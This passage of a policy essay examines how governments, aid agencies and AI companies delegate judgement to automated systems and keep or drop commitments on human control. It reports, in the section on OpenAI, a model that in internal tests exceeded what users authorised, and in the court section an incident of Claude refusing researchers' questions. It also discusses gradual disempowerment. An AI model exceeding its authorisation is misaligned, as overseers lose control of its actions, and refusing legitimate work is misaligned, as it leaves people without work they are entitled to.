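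A separate experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions. These experiments give governments a reason not to assume that c is small, but they cannot establish its value. They are most relevant to leaders who ask a model for advice under pressure and then accept it, because no nuclear-armed state has said that it will let a language model order a launch.

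### Many small delegations

In the game, delegation is a single decision, but a state can hand over its judgement one task at a time. A foreign ministry might use AI to translate cables, then to summarise them, then to predict how other governments will react, and finally to draft its negotiators' instructions. An official could approve each step after a successful trial, and each would fit UNESCO's rule that humans may cede control in limited contexts. After ten years the minister would still sign the instructions, but perhaps nobody in the ministry would be able to write alternatives.

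*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) generalises this worry, arguing that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policy and soldiers to follow orders, and all of them can withhold their cooperation. As AI does more of this work, governments need that cooperation less. States and companies that refuse to replace people with AI may lose to rivals that do. Losses of human influence in the economy and in politics also reinforce each other, since companies that depend little on human workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People could lose the ability to reverse the process without any machine seizing power or anyone breaking a rule.

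Conscripts ordered to fire on a crowd sometimes refuse, and rulers have fallen as a result. A government that used autonomous drones instead would not face that risk. Even if it had complied with every procurement rule, citizens would have lost a check on its power that was not written into any law.

The argument assumes that people would not notice their loss of influence, or would not act on it while they still could. It also assumes that they would have no other source of power, but voters who own much of the wealth that AI produces might keep more power than workers do. States with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison, because their rulers also depend less on taxpayers. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built in advance can survive such a change, though Norway still needs its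 citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how fast any of this could happen. They separate advances in AI methods from the building of useful products and from adoption, which moves only as fast as organisations can change their habits, rules and training. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and think more and more human work will consist of controlling it. They count audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access as forms of control, as well as having a person check each output.

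A slow process leaves time to correct mistakes, but Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of process because no single decision is large enough to provoke resistance. Project Maven took nine years to go from a Pentagon experiment to a system used by every American combatant command. That is slow for software, yet states reached no binding agreement on autonomous weapons in that time.

The two sides differ most over whether competition punishes organisations that keep control or those that lose it. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because unreliable systems lose them money and customers, and that regulators can strengthen these reasons. In the game, this means they expect c to be high. But they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. A company usually pays for at least some of its software's costly mistakes, whereas an army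 that bombs the wrong building in another country may face almost no penalty.

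## How aid, lending and government decisions are delegated

Aid agencies and ministries may delegate decisions because a flood can reach a village before a committee meets, or because a shrinking budget leaves fewer staff to study each case. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, pays for flood aid in Bangladesh once a forecast passes an agreed level. With World Bank funding, Jordan uses a formula to choose which poor households receive cash. In 2025, Albania's government announced that an AI "minister" called Diella would handle public contracts.

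| | Flood aid in Bangladesh | Cash transfers in Jordan | Public contracts in Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | River forecasts | 57 indicators for each household | Company records from public registers (planned) |
| What comes out | A signal to release money | A ranking from poorest to richest | Documents and analysis for each tender (planned) |
| Who can change the result | Officials who agree the trigger before the flood season | The national fund that sets the criteria | The commission that awards the contract |
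| Kind of software | Models of weather and rivers | Statistical formula | Modern AI, including a chatbot |

### Paying for a flood before it happens

The monsoon floods about a quarter of Bangladesh every year, and aid agencies have usually raised money only once people were in need. In February 2020 the UN's emergency relief coordinator committed up to $80 million to schemes that pay out earlier, according to OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data. The money comes from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), the UN's fund for urgent aid. Each scheme combines a forecast, money set aside in advance and an agreed plan of action.

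For Bangladesh, planners started from what agencies could do in the days before a flood. *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* explains that these actions determine how severe and how probable a predicted flood has to be before the money is released. The plan in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* covered five highly vulnerable districts along the Jamuna River and relied on forecasts for one gauging station. Two senior UN officials approved the plan and its projects in late June, according to PreventionWeb's *Flood 2020, trigger analysis*.

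On 4 July the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) put the chance of a severe flood in mid-July above 50 percent. GloFAS runs dozens of slightly different weather forecasts through a model of the river. The probability is the share of runs that end in a flood. The UN immediately released $5.2 million to three agencies, according to the United Nations' *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*. UN-SPIDER, a UN programme on disaster information, reported that Bangladesh's forecasting centre issued a second warning on 11 July and workers began distributing the aid. Without that second warning, the agencies would have paid for preparations but not yet handed anything out.

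The 50 percent threshold contains a value judgement. Let C be the cost of acting early and B the harm that early aid prevents if the flood comes. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

p × B > C

so the lowest sensible trigger is C divided by B. A trigger of 50 percent fits a belief that early aid prevents twice as much harm as it costs. If it prevented five times as much, the trigger should be 20 percent, and agencies would then act on some forecasts that turn out wrong four times in five. Cash is not wasted on a poor family when the river stays low, which is a reason to set the trigger lower. But CERF's money is limited, and a payment for a flood that never comes is unavailable for the next emergency.

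In July 2020 the scheme replaced human judgement, because the forecast determined whether to pay. Officials had already considered the same question in June, when they had time to compare forecasts and argue about false alarms. An official deciding on 4 July would have had ten days before the flood and no better evidence about the river than GloFAS. She might have noticed something the plan ignored, such as a flood on a different river. The trigger would then fail the tracking condition, because it responds only to the Jamuna.

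If the trigger misses a flood, agencies can still ask CERF for money in the ordinary way afterwards, so aid can still arrive, though late. This limits the damage and makes the delegation easier to defend than one in which software makes the final decision on whether a family receives anything. It is also close to the kind of limited context in which UNESCO's text allows people to cede control.

Agencies directly reached 321,715 people, about 18 percent fewer than the 390,000 planned, according to Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*. The World Food Programme's own report, *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* (2021), says the agency's cash reached families 100 days earlier than in its response to the 2019 floods. An independent evaluation by the Centre for Disaster Protection, with support from the University of Oxford, found that recipients were 36 percent less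 likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who received no cash.

That evaluation shows that early cash helped. It is much weaker evidence about the trigger, because one correct warning cannot establish how often the forecasts are wrong. If severe floods came once every five years, two decades would provide only about four cases. Planners can instead test a trigger against old forecasts. OCHA published a Centre for Humanitarian Data report on the trigger model in June 2023, so people had revisited the rule before forecasts for the Jamuna set off another early payment from CERF, of about $6 million, in July 2024.

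### Ranking poor households in Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund launched its cash programme, known as Takaful, in 2019 with World Bank support. CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, reports that the programme pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month. The fund first screens out families that fail basic conditions. A formula then uses 57 indicators to estimate the remaining families' income and wealth, and the fund pays the poorest as far as its budget allows, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*. The indicators include household size and whether a family owns a car, livestock or a business, according to Toh and Braunschweiger's *Jordan* (2023).

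Formulas of this kind usually give each fact a weight, which statisticians estimate from a survey of what families spend. Suppose the fund can pay 1,000 families, and one family is truly the 950th poorest. If its car raises its estimated income above that of 60 more families, it drops to 1,010th and receives nothing. The family may need that car, which may be old, to fetch water. A caseworker who visits can see this, but she can help only if the rules allow her to change the family's rank.

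Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the programme in its report *Automated Neglect*. AP (2023) reported that the formula leaves out some people who are hungry or struggling, including owners of modest businesses. Amos Toh, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, said their hardships do not fit the formula's rigid model of poverty. The organisation also objects to the design itself, which, according to The Intercept (2023), flattens "the economic complexity of people's lives into a crude ranking".

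The evidence came from interviews with applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and from the Bank's documents. It can show that the formula excludes families in need and how this happens, but not what share of them it excludes, because people who agree to be interviewed by a rights group are not a random sample.

The Bank has acknowledged problems with poverty targeting, according to Human Rights Watch, but it finances technologies that it claims will make targeting more accurate, reliable and efficient. Better targeting would address only part of the criticism. With better data, the fund might learn that the car in the example is worthless, and the family would return to 950th place. But the family in 1,001st place will receive nothing even if all its data is correct, because the budget has run out. A decision about money excludes that family, though the ranking can easily make the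 exclusion look like a finding about need.

Human Rights Watch therefore wants Jordan and the Bank to phase out this kind of targeting and move towards universal social protection, such as benefits for every child or old person. The obvious objection is cost, since a budget that pays $100 a month to one family in ten would pay only $10 a month if divided among all families. Supporters of universal benefits reply that a programme for everyone wrongly excludes no families and attracts wider political support, so its budget may grow. Whether it would grow in Jordan depends on politics, and a more accurate formula would not change that.

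The ranking replaces human judgement more thoroughly than the flood trigger does. Anyone can see within two weeks whether the Jamuna has flooded, so a bad forecast is easy to spot. No such event reveals that the formula has wrongly rejected a family. To find these mistakes, the fund would have to visit a random sample of rejected families, measure what they spend, and compare the results with the ranking. It is unclear whether the fund has done this since 2023, or how far it has changed the indicators and their weights. Public evidence about the programme's errors still consists mainly of individual cases.

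Jordan's government runs the programme, but CHRGJ lists similar ones in Mauritania, Morocco, Iraq, Tunisia, Egypt, Lebanon and Palestine, and reports that the Bank has funded data-driven targeting in many countries. A lender that favours one method can shape how several governments define poverty, even though each government signs its own loan. The argument for using a formula is that it limits officials' freedom to favour relatives or political supporters. Human Rights Watch's findings do not refute this argument. A fair comparison would measure wrongful exclusions under both the formula and the caseworkers it replaced.

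### What Albania gave its AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, also presented automation as a remedy for favouritism. "We are a country of cousins", he has often said, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). In September 2025 he told his party that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella, which would make tendering "100% incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Diella was already an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it appears as a smiling woman in traditional dress.

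Diella had no legal power over tenders. The president's decree of 15 September did not name it among the ministers, and Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Article 2 of the decree gave Rama responsibility for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The Albanian Government's published cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. An IT specialist interviewed by DW called the system "just a chatbot", and by mid-October DW had found no evidence that it had played a part in any decision.

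Rama's description of Diella changed too. The announcement had described it as replacing human decision-makers, but he said at a later event that "Diella does not make decisions", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. In another statement, the Albanian Government said that the competent commission would still make the final decision on each tender, using information from Diella.

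Fourteen months after the announcement, even the support was still mostly a plan. When Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing in November 2026, he said the government was ready to start work on the electronic system the model needs, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* indicates that Diella introduced the model in a video message, but that Diella's everyday work was still to help citizens on e-Albania. The economy minister aims to bring AI into public procurement by next autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. That probably means autumn 2027, although a headline of 7 October 2026 in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* put the start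 "within the autumn".

No errors by Diella in tenders are on record, but it may not have handled any yet. If so, it cannot be credited with improvements either. Rama reported in November that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If the figures are right, Albania achieved this with ordinary laws and officials, before AI had any known part in awarding contracts.

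Under the plan, companies would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. The system would also help with technical specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. Corrupt officials can rig a tender before bidding starts by writing specifications that only one company meets, such as a pump of an unusual size. The commission then has only one valid bid to choose from. Software could reduce this problem by warning when a specification excludes nearly every supplier, but it could also repeat it if it copied specifications from old, rigged tenders.

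Much therefore depends on the people who build and maintain the system. El País reported in February 2026 that prosecutors had put the director and deputy director of the state agency that created Diella under house arrest in a case that includes alleged tender rigging. These are accusations about tenders, not about Diella's output. They still undermine Rama's argument that technology has no friends, because the officials who choose its data and settings may favour people they know.

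Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or enabled fraud. The decree at least makes Rama politically responsible, which is clearer than many arrangements for government software. Criminal liability would depend on who did what and whether investigators could reconstruct it. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, argues that the ambition has outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations that safe use requires.

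In November Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for parts of the procurement process, and promised a more useful safeguard. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be confined to Diella's screen and losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. A company that has lost a large contract has money at stake and knows the trade, so it may find errors that a busy commission misses. A Jordanian family with a low rank has as much reason to look, but it has no lawyers and cannot compare its file with other families' files.

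### AI in the UN's own offices

The UN General Assembly cut the organisation's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 percent and abolished close to a fifth of the posts. If an office of ten people produces 100 documents a year and loses two staff, each remaining person has to produce 12.5 documents instead of ten to maintain that output. A tool that writes first drafts is attractive to staff in that position, but they also have less time to check the drafts.

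The World Food Programme has disclosed more about its use of AI than most agencies, and it says its staff make the decisions that follow. The flood trigger is the clearest public case of a UN body letting a machine's output determine a payment, and it relies on river models that predate modern AI. There is no public evidence that a UN body lets a language model divide a budget among countries.

The use of AI in drafting is harder to assess from outside, because the UN does not appear to publish how many of its reports AI helped to draft or how much staff changed them before release. The UN Secretariat produced about 1,100 reports in 2024, and governments rely on such documents when they negotiate. If an AI-drafted summary omitted one delegation's objection, it could change what the others think is agreed, even if the AI made no decision. Only officials who had attended the meeting would notice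 the omission.

UN bodies also advise governments that are introducing AI. According to the Media and Information Agency, the UN's project services office, UNOPS, agreed to give Albania's central purchasing body six months of technical support, including help with new technology in procurement. The UN system's ten principles concern its agencies' own use of AI, so it is unclear whether they cover such advice.

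No UN agency appears to have published an assessment of a named AI system against those principles. Such an assessment would show how often staff overrode the system, how often it was wrong and what happened to people who complained. The nearest equivalents, such as WFP's evaluation of its targeting, have other purposes. The Centre for Humanitarian Data lists studies of the Bangladesh payment, including a survey of recipients and a review of the process, but these were mainly about how well early aid had worked.

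Agencies have some grounds for caution, since publishing the exact method for finding duplicate registrations would help people evade it, and audits take staff time away from aid. But an agency can release error rates without revealing the method. Re-examining 200 flagged registrations at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time.

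## What companies and lawmakers did when commitments became costly

Outsiders cannot tell whether a UN agency keeps its principles if it publishes no error rates. Several companies and lawmakers have been easier to observe because they made specific commitments about AI and had to decide publicly whether to keep them when doing so became burdensome.

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | What happened | What could enforce it |
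|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Kept at first, removed in 2025 | Protest by its staff |
| OpenAI: no military use | Military contracts | Narrowed in 2024 | Only the company itself |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause development if safeguards fall behind | Ground lost to rivals | Removed in February 2026 | Only the company itself |
| Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | US government business | Kept | A contract whose use Anthropic could not monitor |
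| OpenAI: no release without sufficient safeguards | Delayed sales | Release shelved in September 2026 | Mainly the company itself |
| EU: duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 | Compliance costs | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Regulators and courts, once the duties apply |
| UK: limits on solely automated decisions | Fewer automated decisions | Loosened by a 2025 law | The data regulator and courts |

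### Google and OpenAI change their rules on military work

In June 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

That October, Google decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

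Google removed the list in February 2025. Two of its senior leaders, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law. The general language it kept is compatible with most of the contracts that the list had required its managers to refuse.

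No regulator or court could have held Google to the 2018 list. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Maven and some had resigned, which gave the company a reason to act. Seven years later, staff probably had less influence over the company, because Google's main rivals had accepted military work too.

OpenAI had made the same kind of change in January 2024. Its usage policy had banned "military and warfare" uses, and the new version banned only developing weapons and harming people. The company said it wanted rules that were easier to apply, and that the old wording might have blocked work such as cybersecurity and preventing suicide among veterans. These uses are reasonable, and a total ban was a crude way to exclude weapons, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions. Instead, the new policy no longer ruled out other military work, including much of the analysis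 that comes before a strike. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The promise covered building AI rather than using it, but it matters for human control because people can oversee a technology only if they remain willing to stop it.

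Anthropic removed the pledge from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now publishes safety plans and regular risk reports.

The argument has some force, because one company's pause would not have stopped the others, and in the game between two states, a player who holds back while its rival goes ahead gets the worst result. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing means losing ground. Critics can fairly say that the company removed the promise just as keeping it might have hurt the company. Anthropic can reply that withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one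 on its website that it does not expect to honour.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss a different commitment. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted those limits and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

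Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

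Anthropic told the court that these measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts as a plaintiff, and an injunction on 26 March blocked many of the measures before they took full effect. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, also report a surge in public use of Claude, which may have offset part of the loss. Still, Anthropic knew of the threat before it refused, so it accepted a serious risk to keep the commitment.

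The commitment was narrow. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it did not prevent Claude's use in Maven, where a person approves each strike. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans, while the limit on weapons also protects people abroad. But Anthropic justified the weapons limit by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Like Licklider's case for human judgement, that reason will no longer apply if the machine improves enough.

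Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the terms, because it could not see what military users asked Claude. It could not change or switch off a model after delivering it either. The limits existed only in the contract, so when the Pentagon rejected them, Anthropic could only give in or lose the business.

Anthropic's refusal could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That protection is only as strong as the policy, and Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum level of human judgement. In a leaked memo that the California court describes, Amodei called OpenAI's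 safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticising a direct competitor. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

### The Pentagon's case

The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises the Pentagon's position that it, rather than a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, and Congress can forbid the misuse, but voters have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier attached its own ethical conditions to lawful uses, unelected executives could shape military policy, and some of them would have worse values than Anthropic's.

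Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also objects on practical grounds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). No commander would want to depend on calling a supplier for permission during an attack, but a Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the military do so whenever it needed an exception.

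Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the disputed uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that is true, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon, and it was fighting mainly over who sets them.

But "lawful" is a weak standard where the law is out of date. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law does not address what AI makes possible, and states have no treaty on autonomous weapons. Voters also cannot judge uses that the government keeps secret. The argument from democracy does not apply to the people most exposed to American weapons, because they have no vote in the United States. Anthropic does not answer to them either, so its refusal protects them only as long as its leaders choose to maintain it.

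The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company. It is a much weaker reason to ban unrelated business between Anthropic and every military contractor, because a company that refuses to sell for one purpose cannot veto what the military does if the military can buy from competitors.

### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising official policy, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company that argues publicly for limits on AI but does not oblige the government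 to accept those limits.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The result depended partly on the wording of the law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, and that its motives do not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

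The majority feared that a model might refuse to work during a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required bad intent. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

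In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's reading would also make a supply-chain risk of a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The ruling affects AI companies more directly, because the refusals that a developer trains into a model for safety can now count as evidence against that developer. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments on those terms, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

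Both rulings remain in effect. The California injunction blocks the wider measures, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because this court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court had not publicly announced a decision.

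### OpenAI withholds a model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. People cannot properly oversee a system that exceeds its instructions, so this decision protected human control more directly than most statements of principle do.

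OpenAI's safety framework commits it not to release highly capable models without sufficient safeguards, but the company decides what is sufficient. Since April 2025 it has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they may revise it if they publish and justify the change. It is unclear whether the law influenced OpenAI. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that goes beyond its instructions could harm customers and expose OpenAI to lawsuits. A company that shelves a release in September can still go ahead with it later, so the delay may cost it much less than permanently losing a contract would.

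### The EU postpones its duties

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Bauer notes. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028.

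When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready and that several governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi later called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems.

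Because the standards were missing, a company that designed its oversight in early 2026 might have had to redesign it a year later, and small firms could least afford to do the work twice. Regulators without staff could not have checked much. But the Act already sets out in general terms what a reviewer must be able to do, and a supplier can give a consular officer a working override button without waiting for a standard.

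In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which included the delay, as a historic retreat on digital rights. One of the critics' more specific objections is that the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's safeguards, while a consulate that bought its ranking tool that month would have to comply only by August 2030.

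People harmed before then have few alternatives under EU law. Bauer points out that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025 and has not replaced it. A revised directive on defective products, which governments had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers injuries and damaged property but does not help someone wrongly refused a visa by software.

This case shows a limit of binding duties, since lawmakers can change the law that regulators enforce against companies. The process was still slower and more open than a company's edit to its website. The Commission had to publish its reasons, and the European Parliament and national governments had to agree, which took eight months. The Commission had suggested delaying the duties until the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies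 will be able to make the same argument for another delay.

### Britain loosens its rule on automated decisions

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most such decisions on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

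The government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation. Organisations must still tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. Parliament also wrote into law that a decision counts as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by having someone nominally approve decisions. But ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful, so a later government could weaken the test without a new Act.

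The main loss is that protection now depends more on the person affected. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 50 job applicants. If five of them ask for a human review, and every review succeeds, the other 45 wrong rejections will stand. Applicants who don't know they were wrongly rejected have little reason to ask.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed wording that would allow a solely automated decision for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. The law that postponed the AI Act's duties did not include this wording, which was in a separate bill.

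### Why some commitments survived

Google kept its ban on weapons work in 2018, giving up a chance at a large contract, but dropped the ban in 2025. The wording had not changed in those years, so it cannot explain why Google's decision changed. Google's rivals and its view of national security had both changed.

The size of the cost explains part of the pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI could still sell everything else after refusing two military uses or delaying one model, whereas a pause in development could have threatened Anthropic's whole business. But OpenAI narrowed its ban on military use even though that ban also applied to only one kind of customer.

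It may also matter whether a commitment achieves something when rivals don't share it. A company that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons avoids taking part in killings that it thinks wrong, even if another company supplies the army. But a pause by one company may achieve very little, since the aim is to slow everyone down. Leaders can therefore more easily persuade themselves, sometimes correctly, that a promise to pause has lost its purpose.

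How a company abandons a commitment may also matter. Anthropic would have had to sign a new contract under a public ultimatum, with its employees and customers watching, whereas Google and OpenAI only had to edit their own policies. But Anthropic also edited its own policy when it dropped the pledge to pause, and the press noticed at once, which weakens this explanation.

Five company commitments are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and they are even weaker evidence of how often companies break their promises. The companies dropped or narrowed three of the five. Even if the five were a random sample of all such commitments, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share dropped or narrowed would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They are not a random sample, because journalists report dramatic refusals and broken promises but seldom hear about a sales manager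 who quietly turns down a contract. If 100 companies made commitments, 90 kept them unnoticed, and the press covered six broken promises and four costly refusals, the failure rate in press coverage would be 60 percent, while the true rate would be 6 percent. Press coverage can also understate the failure rate, because a company that secretly breaks a promise appears to have kept it.

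## Which arrangements protect judgement better than a declaration

A government that keeps its promise of human oversight still gains little if reviewers cannot do the task. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents on such oversight in the public sector, from the GDPR to manuals for risk scores in American courts. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using it.

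### What Green concluded from 41 policies

Green's first conclusion is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. London police officers who checked a facial recognition system's proposed matches judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

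Green notes exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. He found the documents by searching, so they are not a random sample, and some of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments with members of the public. The evidence supports his view that an agency should have to prove that its own reviewers succeed, but it does not show that reviewers fail everywhere.

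Green concludes that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when passing sentence, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does, the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough for that purpose, and relying on the judge's discretion let the court avoid that question.

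Oversight can also give an institution someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put the system into use.

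### Proof before use

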